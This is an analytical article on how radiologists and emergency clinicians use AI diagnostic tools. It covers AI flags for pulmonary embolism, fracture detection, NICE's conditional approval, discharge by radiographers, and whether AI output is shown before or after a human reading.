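If radiologists combine AI output with their own judgment badly, a hospital might do better to keep the two separate. For airspace opacity, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to use the AI's probability to assign each X-ray to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI output. They valued the radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the assumed cost of a missed diagnosis.

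If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If the cost is very high, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI output. Broadly, the AI should handle the X-rays for which its predictions are confident, and a radiologist should read the uncertain ones without its output. The most accurate assignment of cases reduced errors and saved $4.90 per patient compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray alone.

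For readers who follow Bayes' rule, the same calculation instead makes radiologist and AI together the main choice as the harm assigned to a missed diagnosis increases. The case for having radiologists and AI work separately therefore depends on readers failing to follow Bayes' rule, and training that corrected this would weaken it. The participants had seen only 50 example cases before they began.

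The calculation treats one finding at a time, but a radiologist checks an emergency chest X-ray for many. Even when the AI rules out an opacity with high confidence, a radiologist may still need to check the X-ray for everything else. The model is also seven years old, and a better one would change which cases should go to the AI and which to a radiologist.

### False alarms, distrust and differences between readers

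The average also hides large differences between radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues found that 48% of the radiologists did better with AI. They cite a 2024 analysis in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. They also cite a 2026 paper by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. A department that gives AI output only to its junior staff or weaker readers would be choosing them by traits that did not reliably predict who benefited. Inexperienced readers follow wrong output more often, but they may also gain more from correct output.

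False alarms are one reason clinicians discount a tool. Each one takes time to check, and *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* lists this extra work among the causes of distrust. In a 2024 European survey cited there, 47.2% of respondents expected AI to increase their total reporting workload. In an international survey of 1,041 radiologists and residents, 37% named a lack of trust among stakeholders as an obstacle to using AI. Both surveys record opinions about AI in general, not how many correct flags radiologists reject after a run of false ones.

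At the hospital where 2% of head CTs show a haemorrhage, 73% of flags are false even when the tool works as intended. Three consecutive flags will all be false about 39% of the time, so three false alarms in one night are almost no evidence that the tool has failed. At the hospital with 10% prevalence, this would happen only about 4% of the time, so it would be a better reason for suspicion. A trainee who moves between the two hospitals and applies the same rule of thumb at both will misjudge the tool at one of them.

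In either case, the next flag deserves the same weight as the last unless the tool has changed, because the three false flags belonged to other patients. Scaringi and colleagues' account of a hospital that abandoned an accurate stroke tool suggests that radiologists do not always judge flags this way.

### Agreement on pulmonary embolism

Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Chenhao Tan and Alexander Zentefis studied how radiologists treat AI flags on their own patients and whether this changes with experience, neither of which an experiment with past cases can show. Their January 2026 preprint, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, signed by 389 radiologists at eight sites of an academic health system between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced the AI tool between August 2019 and July 2022. When it detected an embolism, it moved the scan up the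 queue and showed an orange alert with a preview image.

AI results exist for 53,880 of the scans, about three quarters of them from emergency departments. All the agreement figures come from these scans.

| Per 1,000 scans with an AI result | Radiologist diagnosed an embolism | Radiologist did not |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the scan | 89 | 17 |
| AI did not flag the scan | 16 | 878 |

Radiologists agreed with 84% of the positive results and 97% of the negative ones. These percentages are averages across radiologists, so someone who read seven scans counts as much as someone who read a thousand. When each scan counts equally, as in the table, agreement on negative results is 98%.

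The researchers take the 13-point gap to mean that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But a radiologist who never saw the AI output would produce a similar gap. Suppose 10% of patients have an embolism, and the AI and the radiologist each have 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If they work separately and their errors are unrelated, the radiologist will agree with about 75% of flags and 97% of negative results. Agreement is higher on negative results because most patients have no embolism, and the AI and the radiologist will usually both classify those patients correctly.

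For the same reason, 97% agreement on negatives does not show that the human check is safe. If 1% of unflagged patients have an embolism, a radiologist who reads every unflagged scan correctly agrees with the AI 99% of the time, while one who signs them all as normal without opening them agrees 100% of the time.

Radiologists diagnosed an embolism on about 850 unflagged scans, so they were searching at least some of them. Nobody knows how many embolisms they missed, or how many of the 850 diagnoses were right. On some 47,000 scans, neither the AI nor the radiologist reported an embolism. If 0.5% of those patients had one, both would have missed about 240 cases, and the agreement rate would be the same. Independent readers would have to re-examine a random sample of these scans to estimate how many embolisms were missed.

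### Fewer rejected flags

In the first year after the rollout began, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of positive flags. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. The pattern was the same for emergency department scans alone. Throughout the period, radiologists diagnosed an embolism on 2 to 3% of unflagged scans.

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI flags they saw, and others rejected almost none. Part of this spread must be chance, because many of them saw very few flags, and a radiologist who sees two can only reject none, half or all of them. The 44 radiologists with the fewest scans read 300 between them, which implies about 32 flags, or less than one each.

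Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%. The difference was statistically significant, but it came from one of several comparisons, and it does not show which group was right more often. Neither years of experience nor the number of scans read was clearly related to rejection.

Radiologists rejected flags about as often at night as at other times. They rejected 18.5% during the day, 16.3% in the evening and 15.4% at night, a decline small enough to be due to chance. If tired radiologists accepted whatever the software marked, the night rate should be much lower than the others.

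*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* also measures engagement, meaning how often a radiologist hovered the pointer over the AI's preview image before signing.

| Radiologists, grouped by engagement | Share of flags hovered over | Share of flags rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 8.3% | 19.1% |
| Second quarter | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Third quarter | 26.3% | 9.1% |
| Highest quarter | 44.5% | 19.2% |

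The researchers suggest that the least engaged radiologists bypass the alerts and rely on their own judgement, while the most engaged ones examine the AI's evidence and find reasons to reject it. This is plausible, but radiologists may also hover over a flag because they already doubt it. Hovering is also a poor measure of checking, since a radiologist can search every image of the scan without touching the preview. The system recorded every hover as lasting one minute, so the recorded duration doesn't show how closely anyone looked.

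The typical radiologist had already opened the scan before the AI alert arrived in 99.7% of cases. The tool therefore seldom gave advance warning and mostly served as a second opinion during the reading. Radiologists had a chance to form their own view first, although a few minutes may not be enough to finish searching a scan with hundreds of images.

### Workload and deaths

After the AI was introduced, the average number of these scans that a radiologist read each month rose from 5.3 to 10.4, while the number of radiologists reading them fell from 309 to 187. The hospitals may simply have concentrated the scans among fewer people. The preprint presents the rise as a possible gain in productivity, but ten scans a month is a small part of a radiologist's work.

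The average time from the doctor's order to the diagnosis rose from 3.57 to 3.72 hours, and from 3.23 to 3.61 hours for patients with an embolism. This interval includes the wait for the scanner, so it cannot show whether radiologists read scans faster or slower. There is no sign in these figures that the tool led to earlier diagnoses.

The summary of the preprint reports no change in mortality, which does not match its own table.

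| Deaths after the first scan | Before AI | After AI | Change (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 4.34% | 5.13% | +0.79 points (0.15) |
| Within 90 days | 7.05% | 7.73% | +0.67 points (0.18) |
| Within one year | 11.71% | 11.84% | +0.14 points (0.22) |

The 30-day increase is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is still weak evidence against the tool, because patients were probably sicker on arrival in the later period. That period includes the COVID-19 pandemic, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. The figures are not adjusted for these changes.

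Overall mortality was unlikely to reveal any benefit or harm from the AI, because only about 12% of the patients had an embolism. If the tool changed their risk of death by one percentage point, mortality among all scanned patients would change by 0.12 points, which is less than the standard error. The table therefore gives no grounds for the reassurance in the summary or for alarm.

### Patients who had a second scan

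Follow-up scans might show who was right when the radiologist and the AI disagreed. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. According to the summary, when a radiologist had diagnosed an embolism and the AI result was negative, the radiologist and the AI both found no embolism on 54% of the second scans. This sounds as though the radiologists were wrong in more than half of these disagreements.

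The percentages are based on very few patients. They are consistent with groups of 48 patients with an embolism that only the radiologist had diagnosed and 26 patients with an AI flag that the radiologist had rejected. These group sizes also reproduce the preprint's test statistics.

| Result of the first scan | Second scans | Both saw an embolism | Only the radiologist did | Only the AI did | Neither did |
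|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist rejected a flag | 26 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| Only the radiologist diagnosed an embolism | 48 | 7 | 15 | 0 | 26 |

The text is hard to reconcile with these results. One sentence states that after a rejected flag, no radiologist agreed with a positive AI result on the second scan, but the reported 30.8% corresponds to 8 of 26 patients for whom a radiologist did agree. The chart's caption gives 84,640 patients and 4,095 second scans, while the text gives 35,896 and 1,375.

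Even if the numbers were consistent, a second scan would not reliably show whether the first was read correctly. Clots can dissolve under treatment, so a real embolism may be gone within 30 days. When the radiologist and the AI had both found an embolism on the first scan, both found one again on only 36% of second scans, which does not mean that most of the original diagnoses were false. The eight patients with a rejected flag and a later embolism may have already had it at the first scan or developed it afterwards.

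The patients who came back for another scan were also unusual among those with a rejected flag. Only about one in 20 did so within 30 days, presumably because their symptoms persisted or returned. The follow-up scans therefore leave out patients who recovered or died without coming back. The eight cases justify re-examining the original images, but they do not give an error rate for rejected flags.

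### Learning or automation bias

The fall in rejections from 30% to 12% has two obvious explanations, and the preprint does not rule out either. Radiologists may have learned from experience that most flags were right, or they may have developed automation bias and stopped questioning them. The rejection rate alone cannot distinguish between the two.

| Per 1,000 flags | All rejected flags | Correct flags rejected | False flags rejected | False flags accepted |
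|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 300 | 210 | 90 | 10 |
| Second year, after learning | 120 | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| Second year, with more deference | 120 | 84 | 36 | 64 |

Radiologists who learn will stop rejecting correct flags and remain just as good at spotting false ones, while those who defer reject fewer of both. Deference still prevents 126 missed embolisms in this example, but it adds 54 false diagnoses. Many hospitals might accept that because untreated embolism is often fatal, even though some of the 54 patients would bleed from a blood thinner they didn't need. Care can improve on average despite automation bias, which is most dangerous when a tool's flags become less reliable and nobody notices.

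The available evidence slightly favours learning over a general habit of following the software. Such a habit should also have made radiologists less willing to diagnose an embolism on unflagged scans, but the rate of those diagnoses stayed at 2 to 3%. The lack of a clear difference at night also favours learning. Learning would also fit the Agarwal experiment, in which radiologists who barely knew the tool gave its output too little weight. None of this evidence is strong, because radiologists could defer to an orange alert but ignore its absence.

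The fall in rejections may also have little to do with how radiologists think. The yearly rates are simple averages over a group of sites that changed because sites adopted the tool at different times. The vendor also improved the interface during the study. If the software raised fewer false flags in later years, or if more of the scanned patients had an embolism, rejections would fall even if every radiologist behaved as before. With about 11% of scans flagged, an 18-point fall in rejections should raise the share of scans diagnosed with an embolism by nearly two percentage points. The researchers saw no clear change in that share, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which could hide a rise of that size.

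Experts could settle most of this by rereading flagged scans from each year without knowing what the AI or the radiologist had concluded. Their readings would show whether radiologists were still rejecting false flags in later years. Running one fixed version of the software on every scan, including the 54,150 from before the rollout, would show how often radiologists disagreed with it when they could not see its output. Following the same radiologists from year to year would remove the effect of changes in staff and sites. Time stamps could also help, because the alert usually arrived when the scan was already open, and a draft that changed just after an alert would be direct evidence that the alert influenced the radiologist.

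Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis have records of blood-thinner orders and bleeding, and they plan to use the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate the tool's effects on health. If patients of the radiologists who accept almost every flag have more bleeding but no fewer deaths from embolism, that would suggest these radiologists are deferring to the tool.

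## Clinicians who act before the radiologist's report

The radiologists in the pulmonary embolism study could search the CT themselves when they doubted an AI flag. But clinicians without a radiologist's training treat many emergency patients, especially those with injured limbs, hours or days before a radiologist opens the images. If the department uses AI, these clinicians see its output first and may be the only people checking it until the formal report arrives.

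### Who reads the X-ray first

In the emergency departments of Lillebaelt Hospital in Kolding and Vejle, Denmark, doctors of varying experience, medical students, trauma nurses and chiropractic staff make the first reading of images. One radiologist covers evenings and weekends and reports only what cannot wait until the next day. Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026) write in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* that the radiology departments bought a fracture tool to make the first reading faster and more accurate without adding on-call radiologists.

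Experienced specialists also act before the radiologist's report. *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* (Albano, Vignati and colleagues, 2026) describes an orthopaedic hospital in Milan that has no radiologist at night, so the orthopaedist on duty interprets the X-rays.

Radiographers see the images before any of these people. In the UK and Australia, they have long marked suspicious emergency X-rays with a "red dot", according to *Preliminary Clinical Evaluation in Cross‐Sectional Imaging* by Anudjo, Docherty and Akudjedu (2026). The UK's Society and College of Radiographers now encourages a short written comment instead. UK standards also require radiographers to escalate urgent findings, even in hospitals without a commenting system. The radiographer in the paediatric triage case failed in this duty when they saw a bleed and assumed the AI would flag it.

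Inexperienced readers are more likely than specialists to accept wrong AI output, so many clinicians who act before the radiologist's report are less able to catch the AI's mistakes on the image. But they can examine the patient, unlike a radiologist in another room.

### When the clinician and the AI disagree

Suppose the woman who fell also has a sore wrist, and a nurse practitioner orders an X-ray. At Lillebaelt, the nurse would open the images as usual and scroll to the last page, which shows copies with a red box around any suspected fracture. BoneView, the tool used in Milan, draws a solid box for a positive result and a dotted box for a doubtful one.

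The tool has no information about where the wrist hurts, and it may not distinguish an old fracture from a new one. The nurse can check for tenderness by pressing on the bone. If the box surrounds a spot that isn't tender, the fracture may be years old. If there is no box but the wrist is very painful at one point, the nurse still has reason to suspect a break.

A missing box is less reassuring when the examination strongly suggests a fracture. If the nurse puts the chance of a fracture at 60% and the tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a negative result lowers it to about 14%, provided the tool's errors are unrelated to what the nurse found. That is probably still too high to send the woman home without a splint.

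Clinicians at Lillebaelt seem to reason this way. Of 56 who answered a survey, 54 said they were more confident when the tool detected a fracture, but only 32 said they were more confident ruling one out when it found nothing. Jul and colleagues find this surprising, because developers typically tune fracture tools to avoid misses. It is less surprising if clinicians mostly consult the tool when they already suspect a fracture.

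A department needs a rule for when the nurse and the tool disagree. One cautious rule is to treat the wrist as broken if either suspects a fracture. Suppose the nurse has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the tool has 90% for both, and their errors are unrelated.

| Per 1,000 X-rays, 300 with a fracture | Nurse alone | Either nurse or tool |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fractures | 60 | 6 |
| Patients treated for a fracture they don't have | 70 | 133 |

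The real gain would be smaller, because people and software tend to miss the same faint fractures. Even so, a few days in an unnecessary splint is a modest harm compared with walking on a broken ankle. The rule is harder to defend for injuries that need riskier treatment, unless the patient has a second scan before treatment.

### The report that comes later

The formal report is supposed to catch errors that both the first reader and the AI make. At Lillebaelt, an orthopaedic doctor meets a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer every weekday to review all the emergency department's X-rays, and staff contact patients whose first diagnosis was wrong. A patient who goes home on Friday evening with a missed fracture may therefore not learn of it until Monday.

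The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England, recommends a definitive report before the patient leaves. But clinical experts told its committee that delays in practice range from days to weeks, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025). They also said that if treatment of a broken wrist starts two weeks late, new bone may have formed and the patient may need a different operation.

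The radiologist who reads the images later may also see the AI's marks, as radiologists in Milan could the next morning. If the AI fails to mark a fracture and this reassures both the orthopaedist and the radiologist, both miss it, and the hospital's register of errors does not record the miss. Albano and colleagues acknowledge this circularity but do not think it undermines their results. Hiding the marks until the radiologist has finished reading would remove the problem.

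### NICE's conditional approval

In January 2025, NICE allowed NHS urgent care services to use four AI tools for detecting fractures for two years while the manufacturers gather evidence. BoneView and RBfracture are for patients aged two and over, and Rayvolve and TechCare Alert are for any age. Each tool also needs regulatory approval. The manufacturers must confirm every year that the studies are on track, and NICE may withdraw the guidance if they are not. NICE limited a fifth tool, qMSK, to research because no study had compared clinicians' readings with and without it.

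The committee reviewed 16 studies. In one, emergency physicians' sensitivity for fractures rose from 61% to 74% with BoneView. In another, RBfracture raised readers' sensitivity from 74% to 83%. Radiologists' sensitivity rose less, from 92% to 95% with TechCare Alert. None of the key studies found a fall in specificity.

Later evidence supports this. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis of studies published up to September 2025, found a pooled sensitivity of 87% with AI and 73% without it. Junior clinicians' sensitivity rose by 21 percentage points. In *Hip fracture detection on radiographs*, eight junior doctors from an emergency department improved from 89% to 94% with AI, halving the number of hip fractures they missed.

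A hospital would probably see smaller gains than these. None of the studies that NICE reviewed took place in UK urgent care, and the readers typically saw X-rays without seeing the patient or the notes. Clinical experts told the committee that the unaided readers did worse than they would expect in practice. This would inflate the gains, because a reader who misses 39% of fractures has far more room to improve with AI than one who misses 5%.

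NICE nevertheless rates the clinical risk as low, because a clinician still makes the treatment decision and a radiologist or reporting radiographer still writes the definitive report. That reasoning is sound when a hospital reports X-rays the next morning, but weaker if the report takes two weeks. NICE also asks hospitals to set clear local protocols for disagreements. It suggests that clinicians read the X-ray before looking at the AI result, to limit over-reliance.

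Two of its other cautions apply to the woman with the sore wrist. Evidence is limited on older people and on people with conditions such as osteoporosis, which weakens bone. Clinicians who rely on a fracture tool may also look less carefully for other problems on the X-ray.

### Recalls with and without AI

More accurate first readings should mean that hospitals call fewer patients back. Three recent studies looked for this in ordinary work.

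| Hospital and first readers | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig, junior surgical residents | Children whose diagnosis needed correction the next day | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Milan, orthopaedists at night | Patients recalled | 0.22% | 0.18% |
| Lillebaelt, mixed emergency staff | Patients whose treatment changed after review | No significant difference | No significant difference |

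The Leipzig study has the strongest design. In *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026) made an AI tool available out of hours on every second day from April to September 2025. The first readers had between three months and four years of clinical experience. If the difference between days with and without the tool is real, the tool prevented one correction for every 34 children. But with 667 children in the study, the results are compatible with anything from a 63% reduction in corrections to a 19% increase.

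Corrections that meaningfully changed a child's treatment were rare, with eight among 405 children without AI and one among 262 with it. The difference could be due to chance. With or without AI, children stayed in the department for just over two hours, and residents called a senior colleague about equally often. Deffaa and colleagues doubt that a study large enough to settle the question would be worth the effort in a university hospital like theirs, where specialists review every X-ray the next day.

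In Milan there was little left to improve. Orthopaedists made so few recorded errors that the hospital recalled 31 of 13,813 patients in the five months before it introduced BoneView and 27 of 14,842 in the five months after. The recall changed how doctors managed the injury in nine patients before and seven after, and none of them needed surgery that doctors had not already planned. (The paper prints these rates as 0.0006% and 0.0005%, which is about a hundred times too low.)

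At Lillebaelt, the tool may have failed to change treatment partly because its results came late, on average eight minutes after the X-ray and sometimes 23. If the clinician already had the image open, the mark did not appear until they closed and reopened it. Twenty-one of the 56 respondents gave delay as a reason for not using the tool. Only 17 used it every day, although 38 read X-rays every day.

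*Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Novak, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial under way in England. Emergency departments and minor injury units in four NHS trusts switch RBfracture on and off in alternate months for six months, and each group of sites is randomly assigned to start with it on or off. The main outcome is the share of patients with an unnecessary healthcare contact, such as a repeat visit for a missed fracture or a clinic appointment for a fracture they didn't have. Recruitment began in January 2026.

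This outcome matters more to patients than sensitivity does, and the trial addresses several of the gaps NICE identified. It shares a weakness with the Milan study, because the radiologists and radiographers who write the final reports can see the AI's marks. Nobody independent will settle disagreements. A fracture that everyone misses will count only if the patient comes back.

### Sending patients home in Norway

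At Vestre Viken, a Norwegian hospital trust serving about 500,000 people, staff use the AI result to help decide who goes home. The trust introduced BoneView, an AI fracture detection tool, at its four hospitals and one infirmary between August and December 2023. Before that, patients returned to the emergency department after an X-ray and often waited several hours for a radiologist. Severinsen (2026) describes the new arrangement in *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care*.

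| AI result | Tool's confidence in a finding | Where the patient usually goes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 90% | To the orthopaedic doctors |
| Doubtful | 50–90% | Back to wait for a radiologist |
| Negative | Below 50% | Home |

The radiographer considers the image as well as the AI result before sending anyone home, and an emergency doctor can ask to see the patient first. Radiologists read every X-ray the following day. The trust chose fractures for its first AI tool partly because it judged that calling a patient back a day later would do little harm.

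Patients gained the most. Antonopoulos reports in the Radiological Society of North America's daily bulletin that radiographers discharged more than 8,500 patients without fractures and that total waiting time fell by 250 days. That is an average of 42 minutes per discharged patient, if they account for all the time saved. Radiologists saved little or no reading time because they still had to read everything.

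The trust had consulted radiologists about the tool from the start, but not the radiographers, who became its main users. Some radiographers found the new responsibility empowering, but it also caused stress, and they asked for training and higher pay to match it.

Kjetil Gundro Brurberg and colleagues at the trust published an evaluation in March 2026 based on X-rays taken at Bærum Hospital in January 2024. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiographer judgment still essential in AI-assisted x-ray* reports that the AI had 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, with 24 false negatives and 77 false positives. The tool had labelled 57% of the false positives "doubtful", and excluding those cases raises specificity to 96%.

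These figures work out to about 1,250 examinations, of which the AI called roughly 720 negative, about one in 30 of them wrongly. The researchers judged that only one miss, a finger fracture that needed treatment, could have delayed care. Half of the misses were in the knee and lower leg, which made up 12% of the examinations, so a miss was about seven times as likely there as elsewhere. The trust could have a radiologist check knee and lower-leg X-rays before the patient leaves.

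The researchers also compared the AI with the radiographers' decisions. This comparison covers about 1,050 examinations, which probably explains why it includes only 85 of the 101 AI errors.

| AI assessment | Radiographer overrode it | Radiographer followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 28 | 57 |
| Correct | 176 | 789 |

The study found that radiographers using the AI outperformed the AI alone. If every override had replaced the AI's diagnosis with the opposite one, accuracy would have fallen from 92% to 78%. Many of the overrides must therefore not have reversed the AI's diagnosis. A radiographer might have sent home a patient with a doubtful mark over an old fracture, or kept one whose knee was badly swollen but not broken. The press report fits this explanation, because it describes the overrides as changing almost 20% of treatment pathways.

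Radiographers were more likely to override a wrong result (33%) than a correct one (18%), so their judgement added information. But they followed two of every three wrong results, leaving those errors for someone later in the pathway to catch. The trust's arrangement is reasonable because someone looks at the images the next day. Severinsen reports interest in letting radiographers discharge patients with certain types of fracture without a radiologist's oversight. For those patients, this would remove the check that currently makes the AI's misses tolerable.

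### Chest X-rays and stroke alerts

An error on a chest X-ray or a stroke scan is harder to correct the next day. Two of the tools that NICE allows for detecting fractures, Rayvolve and TechCare Alert, can also mark chest findings such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung. Emergency staff in a department that buys one to find broken ribs may therefore also see chest findings, although NICE assessed only how the tools affect fracture detection.

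In the July 2026 pneumothorax study, emergency specialists improved greatly on subtle cases after seeing AI output, which suggests that such marks could help. The cases were simulated, so the study cannot show whether real patients get a chest drain sooner or avoid one they don't need. A correct mark might also draw attention away from other findings on a chest X-ray. Ashiq and colleagues present help for clinicians without a specialist nearby as a benefit "in principle".

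Stroke software can send its alert directly to the phones of the team that would remove the clot. This early release is different because the recipients are used to looking at these scans. They also get another check before treatment, because clot removal starts with a catheter and X-ray pictures of the artery. A false alert is more likely to cause a needless call-out than an unnecessary clot removal. At the hospital that abandoned its stroke tool, direct alerts would have called the team out for nothing about once a week.

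If the team starts preparing while the radiologist is still reading the scan, the patient may reach treatment sooner, though the effect of stroke tools on recovery is still uncertain. If the software misses a blockage, it sends no alert, and the team depends on the radiologist or the examining doctor, as it would without the software. But doctors may come to expect an alert and take its absence as a sign that there is no blockage. Ashiq and colleagues warn of this kind of false reassurance from AI used to prioritise emergency patients.

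### Training and vetting

The American College of Emergency Physicians, a professional body for US emergency doctors, has proposed how to prepare its members for these tools. Its board endorsed the proposals in 2025, and Dash, Macalalad and colleagues published them in September 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*. They write that most emergency physicians lack the skills to evaluate AI products critically or oversee them safely.

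The College wants residency programmes and continuing education to teach doctors how to evaluate algorithms, reduce bias and govern data. Small programmes without AI expertise could use free online modules, and large academic centres would share their teaching materials.

For vetting, it proposes three stages, and a product that fails one goes no further until the problem is fixed.

- **Who and why.** Clinicians ask whether the tool solves a real problem in their department. They also check whether the company has a physician among its founders, experience with regulators and enough money to last several years.
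- **What and how.** They examine clinical usefulness, cost, ethics and technical fit, and map the exact step at which the output appears.
- **Impact and oversight.** They introduce the tool, monitor its effects and improve it. A high-risk tool may first run with its output hidden from clinicians.

The mapping step could have exposed the problem at Lillebaelt, where the result often arrived after clinicians might already have decided. The College also calls for a national advisory council that would publish guidance and shared terminology but could not enforce them.

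These proposals are expert opinion, and it is uncertain how much the training would protect patients. In the trial described earlier, a 20-hour course in AI did not fully protect physicians from wrong suggestions. The residency and continuing education requirements are also aimed at doctors, but the first reader may be a nurse or a student at Lillebaelt and is a radiographer at Vestre Viken.

### Showing the result at once or holding it

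The main argument for showing AI output immediately is that the clinician has to decide before the radiologist reports. If a radiologist will not open the wrist X-ray until morning, an AI result held until then cannot affect whether the woman goes home in a splint. Junior clinicians also gain the most accuracy from fracture tools, and they are often the ones on duty.

The argument for holding the AI output is that these clinicians are also the most likely to follow a wrong result, and may act on it before anyone better trained has looked at the scan. Holding the output does little harm if a radiologist will read the scan within minutes, but much more if the wait is 12 hours.

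For most limb X-rays, the case for showing the AI result is stronger, provided the clinician reads the image first and a formal report follows within a day or so. The delay at Lillebaelt happens to make clinicians read the image first, but it also means that some never see the result. A better design would have the result ready within a minute and show it once the clinician has recorded a first impression.

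The woman's head CT requires more caution. A positive flag could go to the emergency doctor immediately as a reason to phone the radiologist, but not as grounds for reversing her blood thinner before the radiologist reads the scan. A negative result should wait for the radiologist, because the emergency doctor could do little with it except send her home sooner.

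## Ways of dividing the reading between clinician and AI

A hospital must decide when to show the AI output to the radiologist who reports the woman's head CT, just as it must for the emergency doctor. It can show the output as soon as the scan opens, hold it until the radiologist has committed to a reading, or use it only to check the signed report. It can also let software sort the scans, so that AI reports some and radiologists report the rest.

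| Arrangement | Order of events | Error it mainly targets | Radiologist's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown from the start | The radiologist reads with the output on screen | Findings the radiologist would overlook | May fall or rise |
| Shown after a first reading | The radiologist records an answer, sees the output, then confirms or revises | Overlooked findings, and deference to wrong output | Extra look at some scans |
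| Check of the signed report | Software compares the report with its own result, and the radiologist reopens mismatches | Overlooked findings that reach the report | Extra look at mismatches only |
| Assignment | Software decides who reports each scan | Mistakes people make when combining their reading with the AI's | Saves whole readings |

### Output on screen from the start

Many products show their result while the radiologist reads. The embolism tool in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* lays a heat map over the image slice where it finds a clot and shows a grey marker when it finds none. A marked clot is hard to overlook, but seeing the result from the start can anchor the radiologist's judgment.

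AI's effect on reading time is uncertain even for a single task. Kim and colleagues found that readers averaged 179 seconds per brain angiogram without AI marks and 136 seconds with them. Overall sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% with AI, and specificity stayed at 79%. But in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), two radiologists read 100 such scans with and without AI, about 40 days apart. With AI, the junior's median time rose from 107 to 122 seconds and the senior's from 89 to 103.

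The readers' instructions may explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues' readers started with the tool's marks, so they may have saved time by searching less thoroughly for aneurysms it had missed.

Pooled results do not settle how much reading time AI assistance saves. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which AI assistance cut reading time by 27%. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of lung nodule detection on CT, which is mainly a cancer screening task. Showing the AI output from the start saved an average of 11 seconds per case, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about eight minutes saved to eight minutes lost.

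### Output after a first reading

The tool's output can't influence the radiologist's first reading if the radiologist sees it only afterward. In the formula for team sensitivity, this should prevent a drop in *r*, the chance that the radiologist finds a bleed the tool missed.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders in an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. One group saw the AI's verdicts and confidence scores together with the image. The other recorded provisional answers before revealing the AI's output, and could then change them. The researchers deliberately included many X-rays on which experts had disagreed.

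Radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they rarely changed their provisional answer. The AI was more accurate than the participants, so the group that saw its answer from the start could have gained a lot by following it, but they gained only slightly because they also followed its mistakes. Committing first therefore seems to replace some automation bias with automation neglect. The order made little difference for findings that threatened the animal's life, which are the closest equivalent to a haemorrhage.

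Radiologists who committed to a reading before seeing the AI's did not take longer, but this may be because they rarely reconsidered their answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. That would be the wrong reaction for a trainee working at night, because disagreement with the AI is one of the few signals that a scan needs someone more senior.

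Fogliato and colleagues also describe earlier experiments that slowed people down in other ways, for instance by giving AI advice only on request or after a deliberate delay. Participants relied less on the AI and performed better, but needed more time. In the lung nodule studies that Singh and colleagues pooled, showing AI after a first reading added 78 seconds per case, though the confidence interval runs from 58 seconds saved to 213 added. Sensitivity rose in both arrangements:

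| When readers saw the AI output | Studies | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 3 | 64–72% | 80–84% |
| After a first reading | 5 | 21–73% | 38–86% |

Different readers and different scans lie behind the two rows, so the table cannot show which order is better.

### Checking the signed report

Software can also withhold its findings until the radiologist has signed the report. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a design in which a program extracts the findings from the report, compares them with the AI's reading of the images, and alerts the radiologist only if something appears to be missing from the report. *AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays* (2022) argues that this spares radiologists every flag they already agree with. Information in the report, such as a recent biopsy, can also prevent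 some false alarms.

The remaining alerts are mostly false, because the radiologist has already found the obvious disease. Take the haemorrhage tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Suppose the unaided radiologist finds 93% of the bleeds the tool can detect and reports 99% of healthy patients as normal.

| Per 1,000 head CTs | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Flags if the radiologist sees all of them | 135 | 67 |
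| Alerts after signature | 51 | 50 |
| Alerts that show a missed bleed | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Alerts per missed bleed | 8 | 40 |

At 2% prevalence, radiologists might soon decide that the alerts are worthless, as they did with the stroke tool that Scaringi and colleagues studied. But if a second look takes one minute, finding each additional bleed takes about 40 minutes of a radiologist's time, or eight minutes at 10% prevalence. That seems worthwhile, provided the radiologist recognises the bleed when looking again.

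The weakness of comparing the AI's result with the radiologist's report after signing is that the emergency doctor may already be acting on the report. A hospital can avoid this by running the comparison when the radiologist presses "sign" and holding the report until any second look is finished.

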